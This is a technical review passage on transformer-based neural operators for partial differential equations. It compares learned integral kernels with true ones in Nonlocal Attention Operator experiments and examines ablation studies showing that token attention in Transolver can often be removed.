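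For operators, the evidence from trained networks is weaker still. *Generalization Limits of In-Context Operator Networks for Higher-Order Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports that ICON keeps some accuracy when an equation's parameters leave the training range, but largely loses it on new types of problem. Regression with a general-purpose kernel would treat a new type of equation like any other, so this failure suggests that the networks rely on the families of operators they saw in training, though they could still be doing regression with a kernel tuned to those families. A direct test would vary the number of examples far beyond the training range. This is difficult with many current models because they train with a fixed number of examples, according to *Graph In-Context Operator Networks for Generalizable Spatiotemporal Prediction* (2026).

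## Experiments where the true kernel is known

Several kernels can fit the same data, so a network can predict accurately without having learned the right one. In a synthetic experiment, researchers choose a kernel, generate data with it, and compare it with the kernel the network learns. They can then report the error in the kernel separately from the error in the outputs (the operator error).

A single network with accurate outputs and a wrong kernel shows that accurate outputs do not guarantee a correct kernel. Recovering the correct kernel shows only that training can learn kernels of the tested kind from clean data on a small grid. A large transformer trained on measurements of a real system might still fail.

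### A network that outputs a kernel

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlocal Attention Operator*, built a network, NAO, that produces an integral kernel as an explicit result. The data come from several physical systems, such as different materials. Each system has its own kernel K and supplies d pairs of functions (u, f) that satisfy

$$f(x)=\int K(x,y)\,g[u](y)\,dy,$$

where g is known. In the simplest case g[u] is u itself. NAO infers K from the pairs of one system as follows:

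1. Sample the functions at N points. Let U be the matrix of inputs, with a row for each point and a column for each pair, and let F be the same for the outputs. Stacking U on top of F gives a matrix X with 2N rows. Each row is a token, so a token holds the values of all d functions at one point.
2. Each attention layer replaces X with X + (XWXᵀ)X. The d × d matrix W is the product of the learned query and key matrices, divided by √m. There is no softmax, and the tokens themselves serve as values.
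3. After the last of these layers, compute the kernel K = P_u(UWUᵀ) + P_f(FWUᵀ), where P_u and P_f are learned.
4. Apply K to each input and compare the result with the true output. Training minimises the squared difference over all systems and never uses the true kernels.

For a new system, the network computes a new kernel from that system's pairs. This is in-context operator learning with an intermediate kernel that researchers can inspect. The matrix W has one row per pair, so a trained NAO needs exactly d pairs.

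In a simpler version, which Yu and colleagues call Discrete-NAO, P_u and P_f are tables with a free entry for each combination of grid points. NAO replaces the tables with small neural networks that take positions as input. Nearby points then get similar values, and the same parameters work on any grid.

### The kernel as a double integral

The theory covers kernels that depend only on the distance r between two points, as in nonlocal diffusion:

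$$f(x)=\int_0^{\delta}K(r)\,g[u](r,x)\,dr,\qquad g[u](r,x)=u(x+r)+u(x-r)-2u(x).$$

Here a "pair" consists of one position x, the differences g[u](r,x) for every r, and the number f(x), rather than a pair of functions. One function sampled at 302 positions therefore gives 302 pairs.

For the shallowest version of NAO, Yu and colleagues prove that the computed kernel converges, as the grids in x and r become finer, to

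$$K(r)=\int_0^{\delta}\!P_u(r')\left[\iint g[u](r',x)\,W(x,y)\,g[u](r,y)\,dx\,dy\right]dr'+P_f\iint f(x)\,W(x,y)\,g[u](r,y)\,dx\,dy.$$

They call attention a double integral operator in this sense. The proof assumes bounded parameters, a continuous g[u], and a matrix W that approaches a function W(x,y) as the number of positions grows.

Only the second term contains f. If two systems receive the same input u, the first term is the same for both, so the network can distinguish them only through the second.

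### Which kernels the data can determine

A second lemma concerns identifiability. Let G(r,s) be the integral of g[u](r,x)·g[u](s,x) over x, averaged over the training inputs. Expanding the squared output error for a fixed kernel K gives

$$E(K)=\iint K(r)K(s)\,G(r,s)\,dr\,ds-2\int K(r)\,b(r)\,dr+\text{constant},$$

where b depends on the inputs and outputs. A component h is invisible in the data if the integral of G(r,s)h(s) over s is zero for every r. Yu and colleagues prove that the error has exactly one minimiser once such components are excluded. The remaining space is the closure of the space defined by a reproducing kernel, which is G rescaled by how much the data explore each distance.

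Their radial experiment shows how much depends on the inputs. It uses only two functions, cos x and sin 2x, both set to zero outside the interval from −π to π. If these waves filled the whole line, the differences would be

$$2\cos x\,(\cos r-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sin 2x\,(\cos 2r-1).$$

The outputs would then depend on K only through the integrals of K(r)(cos r − 1) and K(r)(cos 2r − 1). Infinitely many kernels give the same two values. Cutting off the waves provides the missing information about K, because the cut-off points move across the kernel as x changes.

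In the double-integral formula, r appears only in g[u](r,y), so the kernel is a weighted sum of the input's difference profiles. This means that every component of the kernel has some effect on the outputs for those inputs. This is an advantage of the linear attention formula, but Discrete-NAO uses the same formula and still learns poor kernels. Some components affect the outputs so little that training barely constrains them.

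### Seven training kernels

Yu and colleagues generated data from seven kernels of the form

$$K_\eta(r)=e^{-\eta r}\sin(6r),\qquad 0\le r\le 11,$$

with η = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Each kernel gave 4,530 pairs, which they divided into 15 groups of 302. There were two test kernels. One has the omitted value η = 5, and the other, r(11 − r)e^{−5r} sin(6r), follows a different formula but oscillates at the same frequency.

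The network infers a kernel from the test pairs. The operator error measures how well this kernel reproduces the outputs of those same pairs, so it does not test predictions for new inputs. The kernel error is the relative distance between the inferred and true kernels, weighted by how much the data explore each distance r. Errors at r = 0 do not count because the difference g[u] is always zero there.

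The comparison includes four other variants. Softmax-NAO restores the softmax, and NAO-u computes the kernel from the inputs u alone. The autoencoder maps the data to a kernel with an ordinary feed-forward network. AFNO mixes tokens by convolution and has no reported kernel error.

| Model | Operator error, η = 5 | Operator error, different formula | Kernel error, η = 5 | Kernel error, different formula |
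|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO | 1.48% | 8.10% | 5.40% | 10.02% |
| Discrete-NAO | 1.33% | 25.81% | 29.02% | 28.80% |
| Softmax-NAO | 13.45% | 66.06% | 67.55% | 85.80% |
| NAO-u | 13.68% | 66.68% | 20.46% | 74.03% |
| Autoencoder | 12.97% | 1,041% | 22.56% | 136.79% |
| AFNO | 22.62% | 68.76% | – | – |

On the first test, Discrete-NAO reproduces the outputs slightly better than NAO, but its kernel error is more than five times as large, so comparing only the outputs would lead to choosing the wrong model. In plots for a smaller number of pairs, the kernels from Discrete-NAO oscillate strongly around the true curve. The integral averages out most of this oscillation, so the outputs can be accurate even when the kernel is not.

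NAO-u gives this result because every kernel acts on the same two input functions, so the inputs contain no information about which kernel produced the data. It can only return a compromise between kernels, which is tolerable for η = 5 because that value is in the middle of the training range.

Yu and colleagues do not explain why softmax does so badly. One possible reason is that each row of a softmax matrix sums to one. In the formula for K, this would give the kernel the same total weight for every system, but the total weight of the training kernels falls from 0.16 at η = 1 to 0.06 at η = 8.

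Fewer pairs make the inverse problem harder. Each cell in the next table gives the error for η = 5, followed by the error for the kernel with the different formula.

| Pairs | NAO, operator | NAO, kernel | Discrete-NAO, operator | Discrete-NAO, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | 1.48%, 8.10% | 5.40%, 10.02% | 1.33%, 25.81% | 29.02%, 28.80% |
| 100 | 1.07%, 6.35% | 7.41%, 17.02% | 1.73%, 14.92% | 34.52%, 35.20% |
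| 50 | 1.56%, 7.19% | 15.95%, 29.47% | 2.29%, 10.31% | 41.80%, 45.30% |
| 30 | 2.94%, 8.04% | 22.65%, 33.77% | 5.60%, 11.31% | 58.24%, 64.23% |

On the kernel with the different formula, NAO's operator error is about 8% with both 302 pairs and 30, but its kernel error more than triples. Discrete-NAO's operator error falls from 26% to 11% while its kernel error rises from 29% to 64%. NAO recovers the kernel much better than its rivals, but even for NAO, a low operator error doesn't guarantee an accurate kernel.

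The experiment also lacks a comparison with a classical method that estimates the kernel from the test pairs alone, by least squares with a penalty on irregular kernels. Yu and colleagues derive this estimator and show that it expands into a series of products that resemble attention layers. They do not run it, because it uses data from one system and NAO uses data from many. Without that comparison, we don't know how much training on the seven kernels improves on a good classical estimate. The data contain no added noise, and the results have no error bars.

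### More varied training kernels

NAO learns from other systems roughly what kernels tend to look like. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding seven kernels built from cosines and seven built from polynomials. They also added a third test kernel, the Gaussian e^{−r²/2}/√(2π), which does not oscillate. The table gives kernel errors for NAO with queries of length 40.

| Training kernels | Training samples | η = 5 | Different formula | Gaussian |
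|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sine kernels | 105 | 4.03% | 12.16% | 1,062% |
| 21 mixed kernels | 315 | 5.04% | 6.92% | 10.48% |
| 21 mixed kernels | 105 | 9.19% | 24.04% | 25.58% |
| 1 sine kernel | 105 | 101.61% | 100.33% | 95.90% |

Training on a single kernel teaches the network nothing useful about others, judged against an estimate of zero everywhere, which would have an error of 100%. This is true even though Yu and colleagues gave that kernel 14 input functions instead of two. Training on the sine family alone gives good results within that family, but its estimate of the Gaussian kernel is far worse than zero everywhere. Training on a mix of kernels reduces the Gaussian error to about 10%. However, the error within the sine family rises slightly, and it more than doubles when the total number of samples stays at 105.

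The two errors also differ widely here. With queries of length 10 and the 315 mixed samples, NAO has an operator error of 10.05% on the Gaussian system but a kernel error of 94.38%. The learned kernel is barely more accurate than a kernel of zero, which the operator error alone does not show.

### Darcy flow and elastic materials

Yu and colleagues also applied NAO to Darcy's equation on a 21 × 21 grid. Each system is a rock with its own pattern of permeability, 3 in some regions and 12 in others. The true kernel for the map from source to pressure is the rock's Green's function. The numerical solver replaces the differential operator with a stiffness matrix, and Yu and colleagues approximate the Green's function by the inverse of that matrix.

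With 50 pairs per system, the output error was 3.19% for NAO and 3.28% for Discrete-NAO, which used 3.5 times as many parameters. For the nonlinear map from permeability to pressure, with the source fixed in each system, the error was 5.28% for NAO and 5.61% for Discrete-NAO. The kernel comparison is a plot of one test case, with no error value reported. Both models capture the main pattern, but Discrete-NAO adds oscillations where the true kernel is zero.

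They then tried to recover the permeability itself by summing each row of the learned kernel and applying a threshold. The result matches the true map well except near the boundary, where the pressure is always zero and so the data contain no information about the kernel.

I find it hard to see why this procedure should work for a Green's function. The row sum of a Green's function is the response to a constant source. For the string, this is the parabola x(1 − x)/2, so a threshold would divide the string into two "materials" even though it is uniform. Row strength would be a natural measure of permeability for the inverse map, from pressure to source, because the matrix of that map has larger entries where the permeability is higher. Without a clearer account of which kernel they summed, the picture is weak evidence that such a kernel reveals the rock's structure.

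The last experiment uses Mechanical MNIST, a set of simulated elastic sheets whose stiffness follows images of handwritten digits. Yu and colleagues used 500 sheets with 200 loads each. With 100 pairs per system, NAO's output error was 4.75% on randomly held-out sheets and 5.58% when they held out every sheet based on the digit 9. Discrete-NAO had errors of 6.34% and 6.01%, and used 7.35 million parameters compared with NAO's 0.30 million. The material responds nonlinearly, so there is no single true kernel and the experiment tests only the predictions.

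### Successors to NAO

The computation NAO needs grows with the square of the number of grid points. On a 64 × 64 grid, the kernel has about 17 million entries. *Neural Interpretable PDEs* (Liu and Yu, 2025) addresses this with linear attention and a kernel network that works in Fourier space, aiming to improve both accuracy and speed.

*An Attention-based Spatio-Temporal Neural Operator for Evolving Physics* (Karkaria, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends NAO to systems that change over time. The method is based on a standard numerical scheme that splits each time step into two parts. The first extrapolates from earlier states, and the second corrects the result for external forces and interactions across space. An ordinary transformer encoder replaces the first part, and NAO replaces the second. In one plotted time step, the encoder's output closely resembles the numerical scheme's extrapolation.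 This comparison tests whether the encoder works as intended, but it does not test the spatial kernel.

In a talk, Yu (2026), in *Nonlocal Attention Operator*, described using NAO for a single law of material behaviour across several materials.

*Data-Driven Integration Kernels for Interpretable Nonlocal Operator Learning* (2026) restricts the model so that scientists can plot and read its kernels. Learned kernels first combine geophysical data across horizontal space, height and time, and a local nonlinear model then makes the prediction. All the nonlocal behaviour passes through the kernels, which makes the model easier to interpret than a deep transformer. However, the learned kernels can still be wrong, and the true kernels for real geophysical processes are generally unknown.

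### The same gap without attention

The gap between outputs and kernels isn't limited to attention. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a network whose design follows the Green's function formula. They chose the equation −Δu = f in a thin box, with u = 0 on the boundary, so that the entire prediction had to come from the learned kernel.

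The mean squared error was 1.12 × 10⁻⁷, but the learned kernel differed from the exact Green's function by about 47%. It was not symmetric, although the true kernel must be, and it was far from zero on the boundary. The true kernel has a sharp peak above 2, while the learned one had a broad peak of about 0.4. Every training run gave the same pattern.

The tiny squared error is somewhat misleading because the solutions are also small. It corresponds to a typical error of 0.0003, while a constant source of 1 in a box of thickness 0.3 gives a solution of at most 0.011. Huang and colleagues found that the model could reconstruct solutions to within about 5% by adding up responses, so the predictions are good but not near-perfect.

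Kovachki and colleagues had found a close match between the learned kernel and the Green's function for the string equation. The dimension probably accounts for part of the difference. The string's Green's function is continuous, but the three-dimensional one becomes infinite at y = x. When the source is smooth, the integral averages over this peak, so a kernel with a broad bump there can predict almost as well as the true one.

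### Reading physics from a trained transformer

Most transformers for operator learning don't output a kernel. In *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) differentiate such networks to find how much the output at one point changes when the input at another point changes slightly. For a linear operator, this derivative is the integral kernel.

The main test is the wave equation on a square, where the input is the initial displacement and the output is the displacement at time 5. The exact derivative is a known sum of sine waves. Waves travel a distance of 0.5 in that time, so the output at a point should depend mainly on an arc of distant points.

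| Network | Output error | Learned dependence, by visual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural operator, 5 × 5 filters | 1.63% | Exaggerates strong waves, misses weak ones |
| Convolutional neural operator, 3 × 3 filters | 2.28% | Captures the arcs well |
| Fourier neural operator | 2.77% | Captures the arcs, with noise elsewhere |
| Galerkin transformer | 3.00% | Captures the arcs well |
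| Transform Once, a frequency-domain network | 5.55% | Fails to capture the arcs |
| DeepONet | 11.82% | Fails to capture the arcs |

The Galerkin transformer, which uses Cao's softmax-free attention, has a larger output error than the Fourier neural operator but a better dependence pattern. Of the two sizes of convolutional network, the one with the larger output error also has the better dependence pattern. Gao and colleagues conclude that the usual error does not show whether a network follows the underlying physics, and the NAO results are consistent with this.

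The training data may explain part of the reversal. Every initial displacement is a sum of sine waves with frequencies up to 24 in each direction, so a network can respond wrongly to higher frequencies without increasing its training error. A derivative with respect to a single point includes all frequencies, so it shows these errors. Some of the noise in the Fourier neural operator's pattern could therefore come from a part of the kernel that the data do not determine. Gao and colleagues improved the Fourier neural operator by building a rotation symmetry into it, which removed the noise outside the arcs.

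They conjecture that networks that work on grids of points learn spatial dependence better than those that use basis functions. The evidence for this is thin, because they judged the patterns by eye and the networks differ in many other ways. For example, the transformer had 12.8 million parameters and the Fourier neural operator had 1.6 million.

This method tests the whole transformer, so a good match does not show that the attention weights are physically meaningful. An attention layer acts on hidden channels, and the layers before and after it change what those channels represent. NAO is easier to interpret because it applies its final kernel directly to the physical input, though the attention matrices in its earlier layers are only intermediate steps. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compare an ordinary transformer's attention weights with a true kernel.

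The check is much weaker when no exact kernel is available. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Gao and colleagues could only ask whether the dependence looked plausible. The region that influences a point should grow with time and become more local as viscosity falls. The Galerkin transformer met both expectations, and DeepONet produced no meaningful pattern. But a kernel could meet them and still be as wrong as Discrete-NAO's kernels were. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the exact derivative isn't available for most equations.

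## Ablation studies of which parts of the transformer matter

Ablation studies can separate the contribution of attention from that of the other layers, which Gao and colleagues' derivative test cannot do. Researchers remove or replace one component, train the altered network from scratch under the same conditions, and compare its error with the original's. If the error stays the same, the network did not need that component for that task, at that size and with that amount of data. A larger error is harder to interpret, because removing one component often removes something else too.

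### How Transolver works

Most of the evidence concerns Transolver, a transformer for simulations on irregular meshes, such as the air flow around a car. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Transolver*, argued that attention between individual mesh points is slow and hard to train, so their network groups the points first. Each layer has three steps:

1. **Slicing.** A linear map and a softmax give every point x_i a set of G positive weights s_1(x_i), …, s_G(x_i) that sum to one. The weight s_g(x_i) is the degree to which the point belongs to slice g. Each slice then becomes one token, the weighted average of the values w(x_i) with weights s_g(x_i).
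2. **Attention among slices.** Ordinary softmax attention updates the G tokens.
3. **Deslicing.** Each point receives a combination of the new tokens, with the same weights s_g(x_i) as before.

A feed-forward network then processes every point separately, and the next layer computes new slice weights from the updated features. Points with similar features share a slice, even if they are far apart. In one car, the windshield, licence plate and headlights ended up in the same slice.

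Grouping points into slices saves a lot of computation. On a car mesh with 32,186 points, softmax attention between points needs about a billion scores per head. With 32 slices, a head needs about a million slice weights and 1,024 attention scores.

As the mesh gets finer, one head of this layer becomes an integral operator. Its output at x is the integral of K(x,y)w(y) over y, with the kernel

$$K(x,y)=\sum_{h=1}^{G}\frac{s_h(y)}{m_h}\sum_{g=1}^{G}A_{gh}\,s_g(x).$$

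Here m_h is the integral of s_h, and the G × G matrix A contains the attention weights among the tokens. Both integrals weight the domain by the density of the mesh points, because the code uses no quadrature weights. The kernel has rank at most G.

In the string example, suppose there are two slices with weights s_1(x) = 1 − x and s_2(x) = x, and the value is the load f(x) = x. The two tokens are then 1/3 and 2/3. If A is the identity matrix, so that the tokens do not interact, the output is (1 − x)/3 + 2x/3 = (1 + x)/3. At x = 0 the load is zero but the output is 1/3, so slicing and deslicing alone carry information between points. Attention would change the coefficients, but every combination of 1 − x and x is a straight line, so no choice of A can produce a curved sag with these slices.

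### Removing one part at a time

Wen and Mishra (2026), in *Does Transolver really need a Transformer?*, trained altered versions of Transolver on nine three-dimensional fluid benchmarks. One is the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard test flow in which smooth vortices break up into turbulence. The network predicts a later state of the flow from the current one. The other eight come from four collections of aerodynamic simulations, three of cars and one of wings near the speed of sound (SHIFT-Wing). Each collection provides a surface task, predicting the pressure and friction (wall shear) on the body, and a volume task, predicting the pressure and velocity of the surrounding air. The full model has eight layers, 32 slices per head and 3.87 million parameters.

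The table shows three of the alterations:

- **No token attention:** a learned linear map acts on each token separately, so the tokens do not interact and A is the identity.
- **No mixing:** slicing, attention and deslicing all disappear, which leaves only pointwise networks.
- **Slicing once:** the network slices at the start, runs an eight-layer transformer on the tokens, and deslices at the end.

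| Benchmark | Error of full model | No token attention | No mixing | Slicing once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor–Green | 0.0756 | −1.5% | 1.04× | 2.49× |
| SHIFT-Wing, surface | 0.0580 | −0.2% | 2.40× | 2.67× |
| SHIFT-Wing, volume | 0.127 | 0.0% | 3.21× | 6.24× |
| DrivAerNet++, surface | 0.193 | −2.6% | 1.52× | 2.25× |
| DrivAerNet++, volume | 0.163 | −2.5% | 1.93× | 2.37× |
| SHIFT-SUV, surface | 0.157 | 0.0% | 1.61× | 2.86× |
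| SHIFT-SUV, volume | 0.0601 | +3.8% | 3.28× | 6.79× |
| DrivAerML, surface | 0.089 | +7.9% | 5.63× | 6.51× |
| DrivAerML, volume | 0.110 | +1.8% | 4.52× | 6.77× |

Removing the attention changes the error by −2.6% to +7.9%. Removing the mixing multiplies the error by up to 5.6, and slicing only once multiplies it by up to 6.8.

The losses of 3.8% and 7.9% are probably real, because they are several times larger than the spread between training runs. Wen and Mishra therefore tried a third option on the DrivAerML surface task, in which the tokens interact through a learned 32 × 32 matrix that is the same for every input. The error averaged 0.0903 over two runs, compared with 0.0917 for a single run of the full model under the same conditions. Interaction between tokens seems to help on this task, but it does not need to depend on the input. They did not repeat the test on the SHIFT-SUV volume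 task, so it is unclear whether a fixed matrix would recover that loss too.

Lower parameter count, limited depth and short training do not explain the large penalties for removing mixing. Widening the pointwise networks until they had 12% more parameters than the full model recovered at most 3% of the gap on DrivAerNet++. On the SHIFT-SUV surface task, the model without mixing had 1.58 times the full model's error at 4 layers and 1.56 times at 16. On the SHIFT-SUV volume task, its error rose from 2.43 times the full model's at 10,000 training steps to 3.24 times at 50,000, while the model without attention stayed within 3.5% of the full model.

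Computing new slice weights in every layer matters less than mixing. Reusing the first layer's weights throughout changed the error by −0.5% to +17%, with the largest increase again on the DrivAerML surface task. Wen and Mishra trained this version only once per benchmark, so differences of one or two percent may be noise.

### How often the network has to mix

The version that slices only once keeps attention and has more parameters than the full model, but it performed worst on every benchmark. It lacks both the repeated mixing and the pointwise processing between mixing steps. Even on Taylor–Green, where mixing hardly matters, its error was 2.5 times that of the full model, so something other than lost nonlocal information must cause much of the increase in error.

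Wen and Mishra separated the two losses by keeping the pointwise network in all eight layers but the mixing in only some. The table gives the error relative to a single run of the full model.

| Layers with mixing | SHIFT-SUV, surface | DrivAerML, surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61× | 5.46× |
| 1 | 1.02× | 1.38× |
| 2 | 1.01× | 1.12× |
| 4 | 1.01× | 1.02× |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

One round of mixing is nearly enough for the first task, while the second improves with every added round.

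They also added four pointwise blocks after the single deslicing step in the slice-once network. This reduced its error from 2.87 to 1.28 times the full model's on the SHIFT-SUV surface task, and from 6.31 to 3.02 times on the DrivAerML surface task. They conclude that most of the extra error came from the lack of pointwise processing at the end, and that more frequent mixing removes the rest.

The second half of that explanation is incomplete. On DrivAerML, a network that mixes only in its fifth layer has 1.38 times the full model's error, while the repaired slice-once network, which also mixes once, has 3.02 times. Both have four pointwise networks after the mixing, but the better one also has four before it, so pointwise processing before the points exchange information is probably important too.

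### Which tasks need the mixing

Removing the mixing increases the error much more on some tasks than on others, and Wen and Mishra attribute this to how nonlocal each task is. In Taylor–Green, the input already contains the state of the flow at every point and the prediction reaches only a short time ahead, so most of the answer is available locally and the error rises by 4%. In the SHIFT-SUV volume task, the only input feature at a point is its distance from the car, while the air speed there depends on the shape of the whole car, and the error rises by 228%.

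The surface and volume tasks of SHIFT-SUV use the same cars and the same training budget, so comparing them isolates the effect of the type of target. Removing mixing raises the error to 1.6 times the full model's on the surface and 3.3 times in the volume. Surface values depend more on the local shape of the body, which the input describes.

Pressure should need the most mixing because, in slow flow, it satisfies the same type of equation as the string. A change in one place therefore affects the pressure everywhere. The next table gives the factor by which the test error for each predicted quantity grows without mixing.

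| Collection | Surface pressure | Wall shear | Volume pressure | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerNet++ | 1.8× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| SHIFT-SUV | 4.2× | 1.3× | 4.5× | 2.6× |
| DrivAerML | 6.8× | 5.0× | 5.6× | 4.0× |
| SHIFT-Wing | 10.5× | 1.5× | 14.8× | 1.6× |

The penalty is larger for pressure in all eight comparisons, as predicted, but the largest contrast is for wings near the speed of sound, where the argument about slow flow applies least. The ranking of tasks is also partly circular, because Wen and Mishra define a "locality gap", the smallest error any pointwise map can achieve, but estimate it from the penalty it is supposed to explain. They suggest calculating it from the decay of the Green's function instead, which would be an independent test.

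### Why the attention is removable

The first part of Wen and Mishra's three-part theory is the limit in the string example. A layer's outputs are always combinations of its slice functions, so attention can change the coefficients but cannot add new shapes.

The second part explains why pointwise networks fail. On the string, such a network receives only x and f(x). The loads f = 1 and f = 4x both equal 1 at x = 1/4, but the true sags there are 0.094 and 0.156. The network must give the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least 0.031, however wide or deep it is.

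The third part concerns how much nonlocal information a network can carry. With 32 slices and 256 channels, one round of mixing passes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 numbers between points, and eight rounds pass at most eight times as many. A network that slices only once is limited to 8,192, however many token layers follow. Wen and Mishra acknowledge that this bound is loose and does not predict the size of the penalties.

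Transolver without attention is provably a universal approximator, since equal slice weights reduce it to the averaging neural operator. The same proof works with a single slice, so it can't be used to predict how accurate a trained network will be. Wu and colleagues trained Transolver with one slice, which makes each layer a plain average over the mesh. Its error was 3.86% on Darcy flow, compared with 0.59% for 64 slices. On a benchmark of stress in elastic materials, the errors were 1.48% and 0.64%. At practical sizes, several distinct learned averages work far better than one, even though one is enough in theory.

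The slices also have to be flexible. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with fixed 4 × 4 squares, the Darcy error was 0.88%, even though the Darcy data are on a regular grid.

Wu and colleagues had argued that attention among slices makes them physically meaningful, because slices that combined different physical states would disrupt it. Wen and Mishra compared slices of a DrivAerML car from networks trained with and without this attention. In the last layer, both networks had slices that matched recognisable parts of the car, such as the front and the sides. So training can produce such slices without attention among them.

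In the first layer, by contrast, both networks assigned every point almost equally to all 32 slices, so each token was close to a plain average over the car.

### The dispute over untied weights

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the token attention before Wen and Mishra did. *Transolver is a Linear Transformer* showed that slicing and deslicing together have the form of softmax-free attention, with the deslicing weights as queries and the slicing weights as keys. In Transolver, one linear map produces both sets of weights, so they are "tied". Hu and colleagues gave each set its own map and called the resulting attention-free layer LinearNO.

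Their explanation for why this works differs from Wen and Mishra's. If every point belonged entirely to one slice, then with tied weights and no attention, points could exchange information only within their own slice, so attention would be needed to connect the slices. With untied weights, a point can read from slices other than those it contributes to, so attention becomes unnecessary.

Hu and colleagues tested all four combinations on six standard benchmarks, which cover flow over airfoils and through pipes, plastic deformation, two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow, Darcy flow and elasticity. The table gives relative errors in percent.

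| Weights | Token attention | Airfoil | Pipe | Plasticity | Navier–Stokes | Darcy | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | Yes | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 12.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tied | No | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 12.29 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Untied | Yes | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 7.11 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Untied | No | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 6.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Untying the weights nearly halves the Navier–Stokes error. But removing attention from the tied version also lowers the error on four of the six benchmarks, so these results do not support the idea that tied weights make attention necessary.

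The tied version in this experiment also seems weaker than Transolver. Its Navier–Stokes error is 12.61%, compared with 8.82% for Hu and colleagues' own reproduction of Transolver. Their formula for the tied weights may explain this. It applies a second softmax, over the points, to weights that are already between 0 and 1. The results at any two points can then differ by at most a factor of e, about 2.7, so every token is close to a plain average. Transolver divides by the sum instead, which keeps the differences between points. LinearNO's advantage over the reproduced Transolver on Navier–Stokes is still substantial, at 21%.

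Wen and Mishra ran the same four combinations on two of their surface tasks, using Hu and colleagues' published code for the untied layer without attention. On SHIFT-SUV, all four errors were within 1.05% of each other. Removing attention raised the error by 0.54% on average and untying lowered it by 0.51%, while repeated runs of the full model varied by 0.47%. On SHIFT-Wing, every combination's error was within 0.7% of the full model's.

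This is good evidence that attention can also be removed when the weights are tied. It is weaker evidence that untying the weights never helps, because neither task resembles the Navier–Stokes benchmark, where untying helped most. In that benchmark, the network predicts ten successive frames of a flow, using each prediction as input for the next. More slices also help there. LinearNO's error fell from 7.71% with 16 slices to 5.63% with 256, whereas Transolver's error on the SHIFT-SUV surface task changed by only 0.6% between 8 and 256 slices.

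The two studies also disagree about which model is more efficient. Hu and colleagues count 36% fewer arithmetic operations for LinearNO than for Transolver. Wen and Mishra measured training time on the SHIFT-SUV surface task and found 7.4 hours for LinearNO and 3.1 for Transolver. LinearNO's code stores two large tables of weights instead of one, and a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include this extra storage.

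### Scores of competing designs

Xiao and colleagues instead gave the tokens a more elaborate way to interact. Their Functional Attention uses learned slices much like Transolver's, but fits the matrix between them by least squares. The next table gives relative errors in percent on the six standard benchmarks. It starts with Cao's 2021 transformer, using the scores Wu and colleagues list for it.

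| Benchmark | Cao's Galerkin transformer | Transolver | LinearNO | Functional Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Pipe | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Plasticity | 1.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Navier–Stokes | 14.01 | 9.00 | 6.99 | 8.00 |
| Darcy | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Elasticity | 2.40 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LinearNO, whose tokens do not interact, does about as well as Functional Attention. Each is better on two benchmarks, and they tie on the other two. The scores come from different groups, so small differences mean little, but both groups followed Transolver's experimental settings.

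An experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that the interaction between tokens matters. They kept the learned slices and changed only how the tokens mix. On the airfoil benchmark, the error was 0.59% with Galerkin-type attention, 0.53% with softmax attention and 0.43% with their least-squares method. Cao's original error was 1.18%, which suggests that the learned slices account for more of the improvement than the choice of mixing does. The test covers one benchmark and has no version with a fixed matrix, so it doesn't directly contradict Wen and Mishra.

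Calvello and colleagues compared their continuum transformers with a Fourier neural operator. For Darcy flow with smoothly varying permeability on a 64 × 64 grid, attention between all points gave a median error of 0.53% with about 600,000 parameters, compared with 0.57% for the Fourier neural operator with 11 million. On a 416 × 416 grid they had to use patches. In the table, "patch transformer" is their adaptation of the vision transformer, and "Fourier attention" is their second design, whose queries, keys and values come from integral operators.

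| Problem | Patch transformer | Fourier attention | Fourier neural operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy, smooth permeability | 0.54% | 0.44% | 0.70% |
| Darcy, permeability with jumps | 1.97% | 1.68% | 3.31% |
| Kolmogorov flow | 1.59% | 0.86% | 2.52% |

Kolmogorov flow is the two-dimensional flow of a fluid driven by a wave-shaped force, and the task is to predict its state a short time later. The transformers were clearly more accurate than the Fourier neural operator, but the comparison was between whole networks. That operator kept 12 frequencies in each direction, while both transformers ended with a convolution that kept 64. Calvello and colleagues report that this last layer had a negligible effect on the overall error. They did not train a version without attention, so we cannot tell from the scores whether attention produced the advantage.

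### Where attention may still be necessary

Wen and Mishra tested one architecture, on fluid problems only, with networks of about four million parameters. Attention could learn more in larger networks or from larger datasets. The aerodynamic tasks have 400 to 8,377 training simulations. The largest dataset, Taylor–Green, has 1.55 million training examples, and removing attention slightly improved the result there. But mixing of any kind matters least on this task, so it is a poor test of whether attention needs more data.

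Tasks in which the network must infer a rule from its input are a more likely exception. Xiao and colleagues trained small networks to predict a sine wave of unknown height and phase from a few observed points. Functional Attention had a lower error with 5 observations than softmax attention with 40, and its error was up to a thousand times lower than that of softmax attention and Transolver. The least-squares step probably explains this, because it lets one layer solve a regression problem on the observations. How the tokens interact matters a great deal here, unlike on the aerodynamic benchmarks.

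In-context operator learning is a task of the same kind. If a fixed matrix replaced the attention between examples, a network doing kernel regression would put weights on the example sags that did not change with the new load. The benchmarks on which Transolver works without attention don't require comparing a new input with examples, because each network learns a single operator during training.

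## Tests on new grids, larger domains and different equations

The ablation benchmarks mostly test a network on new functions of the same kind as its training data. Many applications also change the grid, enlarge the domain or alter the equation. A test under any of these changes is called zero-shot if the network gets no further training.

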